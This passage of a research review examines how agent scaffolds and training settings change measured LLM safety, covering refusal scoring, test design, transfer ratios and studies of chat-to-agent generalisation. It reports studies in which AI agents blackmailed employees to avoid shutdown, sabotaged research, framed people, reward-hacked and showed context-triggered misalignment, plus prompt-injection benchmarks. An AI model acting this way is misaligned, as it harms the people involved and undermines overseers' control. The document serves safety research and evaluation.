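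| Safe or correct answers, % | Multiple-choice | Open | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7 | 53.3 | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3 | 85.0 | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3 | 99.2 | +4.8 |
| MMLU | 85.4 | 76.2 | −9.2 |

These gaps of about 5 to 20 points are as large as many of the scaffold effects in the literature, and they can change which model looks best. GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic model in the multiple-choice form (57.1% against 42.1% for Opus), but Opus was the least sycophantic in the open form (75.0% against 60.0% for GPT-5.2).

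A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open ones, so a lenient judge could account for part of the gaps between the formats. These gaps also don't simply explain map-reduce's losses, because scores on BBQ and TruthfulQA were higher with open questions but lower with map-reduce. The losses may come from switching format partway through, when the final call has to turn open answers into a choice.

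### Refusals that a keyword search misses

An earlier version of the study identified refusals by searching for typical phrases. Gringras later replaced the search with a judge model, as the preregistered plan required. The two methods agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Scoring with a keyword search instead of the judge would have created, reversed or overstated four of the study's five exploratory findings. For example, DeepSeek appeared to soften by 14.2 points on borderline requests with keywords, but moved 3.6 points in the other direction with the judge. The apparent rate at which workers leaked information was 39.3% with keywords and 4.4% with the judge. Only the drop in over-refusal under map-reduce stayed about the same, at 15.3 points with keywords and 13.7 with the judge.

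Keyword searches mainly miss refusals in unusual wording. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared a keyword search with human labels on 200 replies from 32 models. The search found only 53 of the 94 refusals, although nearly everything it flagged was a refusal. GPT-4o labelled 94% of the replies correctly.

An error of this kind distorts a comparison most when it affects one condition more than the other. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests both directly and in a scaffold, but a keyword search catches 90% of its refusals in direct calls, where it uses stock phrases, and only 56% in the scaffold, where it words them differently. The measured refusal rates would be 81% and 50%, a drop of 31 points, even though the model refuses equally often in both. These figures are invented, but GPT-6-Luna's low refusal rate in DrugAgent was also measured with a keyword search.

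Judge models also score refusals less consistently than multiple-choice answers. When GPT-5.2 rescored a sample of Gringras's data, its kappa with the original labels was above 0.9 on BBQ and TruthfulQA, but only 0.49 on the refusal benchmark. Clear rules help, and *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) gave its judge written rules for borderline cases. They count a reply as a refusal if it deflects without offering anything useful, or if it answers on a harmful topic but omits the details needed to act on it. Other testers might reasonably classify the second kind as partial compliance. Whichever rule testers choose, they have to use the same one in every condition.

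Unreadable answers also add to the measured difference. Gringras counted them as unsafe, which makes sense for a product that has to work. Under map-reduce, 5.7% of Opus's multiple-choice answers were unreadable, compared with 0.3% in direct calls. Leaving them out shrinks Opus's drop on the multiple-choice benchmarks from 14.7 to 10.7 points.

### Small tests of real agent frameworks

Gringras wrote the three main scaffolds for the experiment, so results from them may not apply to the software that developers use. A separate exploratory test covered three public frameworks, LangChain, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK, with 50 questions per configuration.

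In LangChain, a sequence of checks for bias lowered BBQ accuracy by 24 points. LangChain's own version of map-reduce lowered it by only four, compared with 28 for Gringras's version with the same model and questions. In LangChain's version, the workers also received the original question, which supports the explanation that lost context caused much of the larger drop. With the OpenAI Agents SDK, passing the question from one agent to another lowered accuracy by six points. In CrewAI, a team of three agents got 48 of 50 questions right and a team of two got 42. With so few questions, a difference of four or six points is only two or three answers, so the small effects could easily be chance, and none of these tests measured refusal.

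On a test of factual knowledge, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK at first differed by 48 points, but correcting a scoring error reduced the gap to 15. The scoring program searched for a single capital letter and counted the word "I", as in "I can determine that", as answer option I. This error affected the SDK's long answers but not CrewAI's one-letter answers.

In another test, the software left the answer options out of the BBQ prompts, so no model in any of the frameworks ever chose "unknown". This looked like a large increase in bias. Gringras found both errors by reading the prompts and answers. Statistical checks would not have caught them, because the numbers looked plausible.

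The study mostly tests bias, truthfulness and sycophancy, and only one of its benchmarks tests refusal. Its models had no tools that could do harm. The near-zero averages for ReAct and the critic therefore do not contradict the much larger effects other studies found on harmful requests.

### Designing a sound test of refusal

A better test of refusal would start with a direct call and add the parts of the scaffold one at a time, keeping the user's request identical throughout. It might have these conditions:

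| Condition | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Direct call | the request in the model's own chat template |
| Direct call, repeated | nothing, to show how much the rate varies by chance |
| Instructions | the scaffold's system prompt |
| Visible tools | the tool schemas |
| Full scaffold | working tools and the loop of repeated model calls |

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, explains that the repeated condition, which he calls a null test, is useful because any difference between two runs of an unchanged model must be noise. He also recommends a positive control, a change that should definitely affect the result. If the test can't detect that change, its failure to detect an effect of the scaffold is weak evidence that there is none. In a refusal study, the positive control could be a system prompt that tells the model to decline all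 requests about a certain topic.

Rodríguez and colleagues wrote each instruction in three ways and averaged the results so that no finding depended on a single wording. The effect of a step can also depend on the steps before it, as it did in Liu and colleagues' planner experiment, so testers should try at least one other order.

Other settings, including reasoning and the server instance, have to stay fixed. Kaplan fine-tuned a small model on medical advice that was mostly harmful, and its answers on one measure of self-interest became 30 points less aligned with reasoning off but barely changed with it on. The same unmodified model varied by up to three points between server instances. Testers should also check which model answered. Gringras had to discard 2,000 sycophancy answers because the provider had served Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro.

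Each harmful request also needs a harmless twin that uses the same tools, to show whether a model avoids harm or just avoids tools. If the harmful task is to email tenants a forged eviction notice, the twin could be to email them about a planned water shut-off. In Gupta and colleagues' data, Command R 7B had the lowest rate of unsafe calls, at 11% of harmful requests, but every call it made on those requests was unsafe. It also called tools on only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama-3.1-70B.

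*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found that in 33.6% of the cases in which models let a tool call go ahead, they also refused in writing. Testers should therefore record, for every run, whether the agent attempted the harmful action, whether the action succeeded and whether the agent refused in words. They should also check how much the result depends on the definition of refusal. Cartagena and Teixeira prepared strict, medium and lenient versions of their definition for this reason.

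A direct call has no tools, so testers can't score actions there. Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that this difference in scoring could contribute to the gap they measured. Testers can use tasks whose harmful output is text in every condition, as Takehi and colleagues did. They can also have one judge read the replies from all conditions, with a rule for scoring refusals that only cite a missing tool. Gringras removed visible traces of the scaffold from the answers before scoring, so the judge couldn't tell which condition they came from.

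### How many requests are enough?

Because every condition uses the same requests, testers can compare the results request by request. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows that such a paired comparison usually needs fewer questions, since it removes the variation that comes from some questions being harder than others. With one answer per request in each condition, his formula for the number of requests becomes

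n = (z₁ + z₂)² × Var(d) / δ²

For each request, d is −1 if the scaffold removes a refusal, +1 if it adds one and 0 if nothing changes. δ is the smallest average change worth detecting. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84.

Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests directly and 85% in a scaffold, so δ is 0.05. The scaffold loses refusals on 10% of the requests and gains them on 5%. The variance of d is then 0.10 + 0.05 − 0.05² = 0.1475, and

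n = 2.8² × 0.1475 / 0.05² ≈ 463

The test needs about 463 harmful requests if every condition uses the same ones, or about 682 per condition if each uses a different set. Detecting a change half as large would take roughly four times as many.

Many comparisons in this field use far fewer requests. With the 50 requests Lee and colleagues used, and the same share of changed answers, a test could reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more. With Kaplan's 35 harmful requests, the smallest detectable shift would be 11 to 23 points, depending on the model and settings.

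Rewording the same requests is a poor way to reach 463 requests, because five versions of one harmful request tend to get similar answers and so carry less information than five separate requests. Miller found that accounting for related questions can make the standard error up to three times as large. Asking each question several times does help if a model's answers vary. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

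A test that finds no difference should also report how large a difference it could have missed. Kaplan does this by giving the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90% confidence interval. If that range is ±12 points, the scaffold could still be removing up to 12 refusals per 100 requests.

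## Safety training in one setting, tested in another

The experiments so far change what surrounds a finished model. Developers face a related problem earlier, when they train a model to behave safely in one setting and hope it will do the same in others. If safety training in chat barely changes how a model behaves as an agent, developers need safety data from agent settings too, and perhaps from many different scaffolds.

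### The assumption that training carries over

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that current safety training rests on two assumptions, which mirror the ones behind safety questionnaires. The first, "Training-Scaffold-generalization", is that a model that learns good behaviour from training examples will also behave well in scaffolds added later. The second, "Training-Situation-generalization", is that it will behave well in the real situations it meets. Researchers have written a good deal about new situations but much less about new scaffolds.

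The standard training methods mostly compare two text answers to one short prompt and reinforce the better one. An agent differs from this setting in its inputs, outputs and repeated steps, as described earlier, and also in its internal processing, because its scaffold prompts it to plan and gives it a memory. Its actions can also cause harm in combination, even if each one looks safe.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young illustrate the difference in inputs with a model that is about to be replaced. A questionnaire states this outright and asks whether the model would secretly copy itself. An agent would have to infer that it was being replaced from an email about a new version, surrounded by chat about lunch and a fire safety policy.

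Training inside a scaffold would narrow the gap but probably would not close it. Outside developers build most of the scaffolds a model will run in, and a model trained in one may still behave badly in another. Training agents also takes more computing power, and long runs are harder to judge than short answers.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young draw their evidence, which they call preliminary, mainly from studies in which models that behave well in chat misbehave as agents. In one, by Lynch and colleagues, agents built on models from all the leading developers blackmailed company employees to avoid being shut down, in up to 96% of cases. Such comparisons don't show how the agents would have behaved without safety training. A model can be less safe as an agent than in chat and still be much safer than it was before training.

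The best reply to their argument is that safety training could teach a model a general concept of harm, which it would then apply in any format. Measurements of activations give this some support, since models represent harm both in chat and when using tools. But the same models often carried out harmful requests anyway, so a model that recognises harm may still need training to refuse. The disagreement is therefore about how much of the gain from training appears in a new setting, which researchers can measure.

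### The transfer ratio

Transfer can be defined as the gain in the new scaffold divided by the gain in the training scaffold:

T = (N₁ − N₀) / (S₁ − S₀)

S₀ and S₁ are the safety scores (for example, the refusal rate on harmful requests) in the training scaffold before and after training. N₀ and N₁ are the corresponding scores in the new scaffold.

Suppose a model refuses 40% of harmful requests in scaffold A and 30% in scaffold B. After its developers train it in A, it refuses 90% in A and 50% in B. The gains are 50 and 20 points, so T is 20/50, or 0.4. These figures are invented, but they show that a tester needs scores from before training, because 10 points of the final 40-point difference already existed then.

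A ratio of 1 means the whole safety gain carried over to the new scaffold, 0 means none of it did, and a negative ratio means training made the model less safe there. The ratio is unstable when the gain in the training setting is small. A model that has learned to refuse everything can also get a high ratio, so testers need harmless twins here too.

The same calculation works for other changes, but they answer different questions. Take an agent that has learned to refuse to forge invoices:

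| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | A user asks the agent to forge a medical certificate. |
| Wording | A user asks for the same forged invoice but calls it a replacement copy. |
| Later training | The developers go on to train the agent to finish more office work. |
| Scaffold | The original request arrives with a different system prompt, tool format and loop. |

Most of the training studies test whether safety training still works on new tasks, with new wording or after later training. Some test whether it carries over from chat to agent work, and an agent could fail that test even if it passed the other three.

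### From chat to agents

*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) is the study most relevant to the worry about scaffolds. Reward hacking means earning reward in training by a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. A model that learns to do this can start to misbehave much more widely, which researchers call emergent misalignment. According to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, standard training from human feedback made a model misaligned in this way behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. In terms of the transfer ratio, the gain in chat was large, but much of it did not carry over.

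However, the chat training had to undo misbehavior the model had already learned. The model may have learned to behave well only where the context looked like chat.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of explanation on a smaller scale. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, which earlier work had shown to cause emergent misalignment. They then trained it on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. Misaligned answers almost disappeared on the usual test questions, such as how to make a quick buck, but they were about ten times more common when a system prompt told the model to write its answer inside a Python string, a format close to the insecure-code data.

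The tenfold higher rate was still only 0.41%, so the chat training had removed nearly all of the problem. Mixing the two kinds of data in one training run worked far less well. With 20% insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time without the Python format and 22.3% of the time with it. A developer who tested only in chat would have missed the problem in either case, but the problem was serious only in the mixed run. These tests changed the answer format without adding tools or an agent loop, and they measured misaligned answers rather than refusals.

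One remedy, inoculation prompting, is meant to prevent the misbehaviour from spreading. Developers add a statement to the training prompts that makes the bad behaviour acceptable, for example that reward hacking is allowed on this coding task. The model is then less likely to learn that it is generally badly behaved. Dubiński and colleagues report that this substantially reduced misalignment in MacDiarmid and colleagues' training.

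Inoculation had a side effect in the researchers' own experiments. They trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, with an inoculation prompt: a system prompt that asked for wrong answers. When that prompt was used again at test time, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. The second case is closer to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. In other experiments, harmless prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt also brought the misbehaviour back. Inoculation can therefore leave misbehaviour that appears only in certain contexts, and a scaffold's system prompt might create such a context.

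### A laboratory's account

In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic describes how it changed its safety data. The paper starts from tests in which Claude 4 models, acting as agents in a fictional company, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. At the time, nearly all of Anthropic's training environments for harmlessness were chats without tool calls.

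They considered whether some part of the training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, which left the model to fall back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including stories about dangerous AI. One sign of this was that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

One experiment came close to testing the effect of a scaffold in training. The researchers took chats in which a user makes a harmful request and, without changing the user's message, added longer, more varied system prompts and definitions of tools that were of no use for the request. A model trained on a mixture that included these modified chats improved faster on the agent tests than one trained only on the original chats.

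The post's introduction calls the resulting drop in misalignment substantial, but its results section calls the improvement "small but significant". The more modest description is probably safer to rely on. Tools and system prompts changed together, so either could have caused the improvement. The tests measured whether an agent would commit misconduct on its own initiative, not whether it would refuse to help a harmful user.

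The same post has the best evidence that chat training can carry over to agent settings. The researchers wrote chats in which a user faces a dilemma and could reach a reasonable goal by breaking norms or evading oversight. Claude has no tools in these chats and gives the user advice. The researchers compared training on these chats with training on agent scenarios much like the tests. The table gives the average rate of misconduct in three kinds of agent test: blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

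| Extra training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount, million tokens | Misconduct, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22 |
| Agent scenarios in which the model behaves well | 30 | 15 |
| Agent scenarios with better ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 | about 3 |
| More of the same | about 85 | about 1 |
| Chats giving advice on dilemmas | 3 | about 1 |

The chat data worked as well as the best agent data with about 1/28 as much text. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing the chats, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19%.

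This is hard to reconcile with the view that safety training in chat can't affect how agents behave. The chats and the tests both concerned whether a goal justifies breaking the rules, but they differed in format and in who had to decide. The result therefore suggests that safety training can carry over from chat to agent work if it teaches the right kind of judgement. It is less informative about whether ordinary examples of refusal would do the same. If they wouldn't, that may explain why MacDiarmid and colleagues' standard chat training did so much worse, although their model also started out worse.

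Training a model on scenarios close to a test can give a misleadingly good score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on such scenarios and almost stopped blackmailing, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training. The two models differ in many other ways, so the training may not explain the gap. Anthropic reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but its follow-up later found worrying behaviour in new simulated deployments.

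### Why safety might be harder to generalise than skill

Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that better training data may not be enough, because the link between a task and a safe way of doing it is more complex than the link between the task and any way of doing it, safe or not. They prove a version of this for a simple mathematical system and then test it on neural networks.

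In the system, a controller tries to keep a state x close to zero at low cost. After the controller takes action u, the next state is

x′ = Ax + Bu + Dw

where w is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, and A, B and D are fixed matrices. A task is a matrix Q that sets how costly each kind of deviation is. Another matrix, R, sets the cost of acting. For each task there is a best controller K(Q), which chooses the action u = K(Q)x. The "unsafe" controller ignores the possibility of hostile disturbances. The "safe" one gets the best result it can against the worst disturbances within a limit.

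A learner sees the right controllers for some tasks and has to guess the rest. That is harder if a small change in the task calls for a large change in the controller. The Lipschitz constant measures the steepest such change:

Lip(K) = sup ‖K(Q₁) − K(Q₂)‖ / ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖

The supremum, sup, is the upper limit of this fraction over all pairs of different tasks, and the double bars measure the size of a matrix. Slutzky and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions,

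Lip(K_safe) ≥ c × Lip(K_unsafe), with c = α³ / [‖A‖ (2 + 4‖B‖² ‖R⁻¹‖)]

The number α lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how well the extremes of A, B and R line up. In the simplest case, α, B and R are all 1, and c is 1/(6‖A‖). If ‖A‖ is 0.05, c is about 3.3, so the safe controller's maximum slope is at least three times as large. If ‖A‖ is 0.2, c is 0.83, and the theorem no longer guarantees that safety is harder. The safe controller had the larger constant in all the simulations, even for systems that didn't meet the theorem's conditions.

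The Lipschitz constant describes a worst case, so one steep region is enough to make it large even if safe control is easy to learn elsewhere. The theorem also covers only one kind of safety, coping with disturbances. The argument therefore depends heavily on the experiments. In one, a small network learned to fly a simulated quadcopter to a target by copying a teacher. When the teacher avoided banned areas, the network's error was 0.61 for targets seen in training and 144.69 for new ones. When the teacher ignored the banned areas, the errors were 0.33 and 24.81.

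The experiment closest to language-model agents used Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. It learned to copy how GPT-5.2 did office tasks, such as creating a customer account, in a simulated web browser. GPT-5.2 did the tasks either with or without safety rules in its prompt. The rules included telling the user before saving personal data and warning about invalid email addresses. The table gives the distance between Llama's actions and GPT-5.2's.

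| Imitation error | Tasks seen in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher with safety rules | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| Teacher without safety rules | 15.8 | 16.9 |

The student copied both teachers about equally well on familiar tasks. On new tasks, its error rose by 9.5 with the safe teacher and by 1.2 with the other teacher. This fits the theory, but a larger error doesn't necessarily mean unsafe behaviour, because a student can depart from its teacher in harmless ways. The student also seems to have had no copy of the safety rules, so it had to infer from examples when to give a warning. A deployed agent often has its rules in the system prompt.

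### Learned restraint on new tasks and tools

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, reports a more hopeful result for a model that could read the rules. Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B by reinforcement learning on tasks where breaking a stated rule increases the reward. In one type of task, the agent uses an outside service to complete jobs. The instructions limit the number of calls, but nothing enforces the limit, and extra calls get more work done and earn more reward. The agent can always finish the task within the rules.

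One copy of the model was rewarded only for its work. Another received the same reward, minus a fixed penalty if it broke a rule at any point in the run. Before training, the model finished the task without a violation in 72.9% of attempts. Training without the penalty lowered this rate to 25.0%, while training with the penalty raised it to 91.7%. The model trained with the penalty had not simply learned to avoid the service, because it made more calls when the instructions allowed them.

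Shen then tested the two kinds of training on situations that the models had not met:

| New situation | Measure | Work reward only, % | With penalty, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rules on evidence change during the task | finished safely | 53.1 | 89.1 |
| An approval brings new requirements with it | finished safely | 27.1 | 62.5 |
| Trained on reports about software repair, tested on sharing out resources | violations that paid off | 45.2 | 27.4 |

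The restraint also held when the wording changed and when each account had its own limit instead of sharing one. When Shen took the tasks with changing evidence rules and reset them in warehouses, finance, factories and public services, with new tool names, the penalty still raised the rate of safe completion by 12.5 to 50 percentage points.

These gains look larger than they would in the transfer ratio because they are measured against the work-only model, which training had made less safe. On the limited-calls task, the model trained with the penalty beat the work-only model by 67 points but the original model by only 19. Some of the gain may therefore come from preventing that loss of safety rather than improving on the original model. The results also come from one small model, and they show how well it obeys stated limits, not whether it refuses harmful requests.

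Shen's findings are consistent with the theorem. They suggest that restraint generalises better when the rules are in the prompt and the model only has to learn to follow them. The training methods also differed. Slutzky and colleagues trained a student model to copy a teacher, while Shen's model learned from the consequences of its own actions.

Testing a safety method with tools it wasn't trained on comes closer to testing it in a new scaffold. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) addresses harmful aims that a user spreads over several innocent-looking requests. The researchers left the model's weights unchanged and trained a small add-on that reads the conversation so far and feeds a learned signal into the model before each action. They trained it on 55 tasks with file-system tools, and their tests included eight other sets of tools, among them databases, GitLab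 and an online shop.

| | ASR with file-system tools, % | ASR with other tools, % | Transfer ratio | Share of successful attacks removed, other tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 75.7 → 2.9 | 59.0 → 6.1 | 0.73 | 90% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 78.6 → 0.0 | 41.0 → 0.0 | 0.52 | 100% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 75.7 → 12.9 | 63.4 → 6.8 | 0.90 | 89% |

The protection carried over well in all three models. The ratios, calculated here from the published rates, can understate transfer. Ministral has the lowest ratio even though no attack succeeded with the new tools after training, because its ASR there was lower to begin with and could not fall as far. Studies of transfer should therefore also report the share of failures removed. The file-system test had 70 tasks and probably included the training tasks, which would inflate the gain there and make the ratios too small.

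The add-on helped much less on AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark. Qwen's ASR fell from 20.7% to 13.1%, so attacks still succeeded nearly two thirds as often as before. The training had covered harmful users rather than planted instructions, and AgentDojo also has its own tasks and tools. Dai and colleagues want a defence that also works across agent software, but this test mainly shows that the add-on works across tools.

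### Safety gains after further training

Developers usually keep training a model after safety training, so safety gains also have to survive the later training. Plaut (2026) studied this in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, using ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. In one, the user asks the agent to raise a patient's dose of a diabetes drug without saying by how much. A safe agent would ask for the amount, but before the new training, Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and entered it in the patient's record.

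All 19 open-weight models that Plaut tested scored poorly on safety. Four of them, which he later trained himself, had already received safety training from their developers. This partly supports Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young. But ToolEmu mostly tests whether models take care with legitimate requests, and training a chat model to refuse harmful requests doesn't obviously teach that.

Plaut trained the four models on pairs of agent runs, so that they came to prefer the safer run of each pair. He then trained them in the same way to prefer the more helpful run. To see how much of the safety gain remained, he calculated

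persistence = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness only) / (safety after safety only − safety after helpfulness only)

A hypothetical model scores 1.0 on ToolEmu's 0-to-3 scale after helpfulness training alone, 2.5 after safety training alone, and 2.26 after safety training followed by helpfulness training. Its persistence is (2.26 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0) = 0.84, meaning that 84% of the gain from safety training remained. The measured average was also 84%, and averages for individual models ranged from 64% to 105%.

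By contrast, when safety training came second, only 4% to 11% of the gain in helpfulness survived on average. This strengthens Plaut's own doubt that the helpfulness training may have been weak, and therefore only a mild test of whether safety lasts. Across all the training runs, the safer a model became, the less helpful it was. Plaut tested on new tasks, with a different judge from the one that had chosen the training pairs, but used the same scaffold throughout.

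Further training did more damage in a study of search agents. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) took Qwen and Llama models that could already refuse and trained them to answer harmless factual questions with a search tool. Refusal scores on harmful requests stayed about the same, going from 91.8% to 92.5% for Qwen and from 96.2% to 97.1% for Llama. A standard refusal test would have found no problem, but the trained Llama model wrote harmful search queries in 57.1% of cases when it could search the web.

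The loss became clear when a short cue led the models to search before they could refuse. The original models often turned a harmful request into a safer query, such as one about the legal consequences of money laundering. The search-trained models tended to repeat the harmful request as a query and then search again for further steps. This agrees with the earlier evidence that refusal depends on how an answer begins.

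Yang and colleagues report that the safety of the queries fell by up to 68.6% in Qwen and 69.6% in Llama. It is unclear how much of the fall is due to the training. They describe the Llama figure in one place as a fall relative to the original models and in another as the effect of the cue on the trained ones. The original models' queries were not very safe either, scoring only 36.1 and 27.6 out of 100 in a related test that apparently included the cue. A drop of 69 points from those scores would be impossible.

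Search training probably made the models' queries less safe by moving their activations along a direction that is linked to harmful queries and already existed in the original models. Penalizing this movement during training returned the safety of the queries to its original level within 200 steps, without lowering accuracy on the factual questions. This partial fix needed no harmful training data beyond the examples used to find the direction.

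Plaut's models may have stayed safe because they learned safety in the same agent setting where they were later trained to be helpful. Yang and colleagues' models learned to refuse before they learned to search, so they had not been taught what a safe search looks like. The two studies also differ in training method, models and tests. Training a model first to search safely and then to answer factual questions would show whether the order of training explains the difference in results.

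### Training in one scaffold, testing in another

Researchers do test whether skills learned in one scaffold carry over to others. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) trained models with reinforcement learning in the ReAct scaffold and then tested them in three others. In one of those, MLE-Agent, the larger model submitted valid work 83.9% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a version trained to copy example runs from a single scaffold.

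*DCAS* (2026) found that training coding agents on runs that contained explicit plans helped them even in scaffolds they had never seen. But every fine-tuned model's success rate varied more between scaffolds than any base model's did, so fine-tuning had made the choice of scaffold matter more.

A model can also score low in a new scaffold because it has trouble using the software. In *CoTrace* (2026), a model trained on example runs solved 24.7% of a set of programming problems in a minimal scaffold and 35.0% in the one adapted to it. Much of the difference probably came from runs that ended without a proposed fix, which fell from 155 to 64. In a safety test, the same trouble could make safety training seem to have carried over when the agent had only become worse at using the software.

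A limited search found no study that trains refusal in one agent framework or multi-agent system and measures it in another. The work on chat templates comes close because it trains and tests models in different formats, but a template is only one part of a scaffold.

In the missing experiment, researchers would measure how often one model refuses in two scaffolds, train a separate copy in each scaffold on the same harmful requests and similar but harmless ones, and then test both copies in both scaffolds. A third copy, trained only in chat, would show whether training in a scaffold is worth the extra effort. For a multi-agent system, they could train an executor on requests that come straight from users and test it on the same requests after a planner has passed them on.

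If models learn a general understanding of harm and act on it, the transfer ratio should be close to 1 in every direction. If Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young are right, the ratio should fall as the scaffolds become less alike. A fourth copy could be trained in several scaffolds and tested in a new one, to see whether variety in training helps, as Anthropic's experiment with unused tools suggests.
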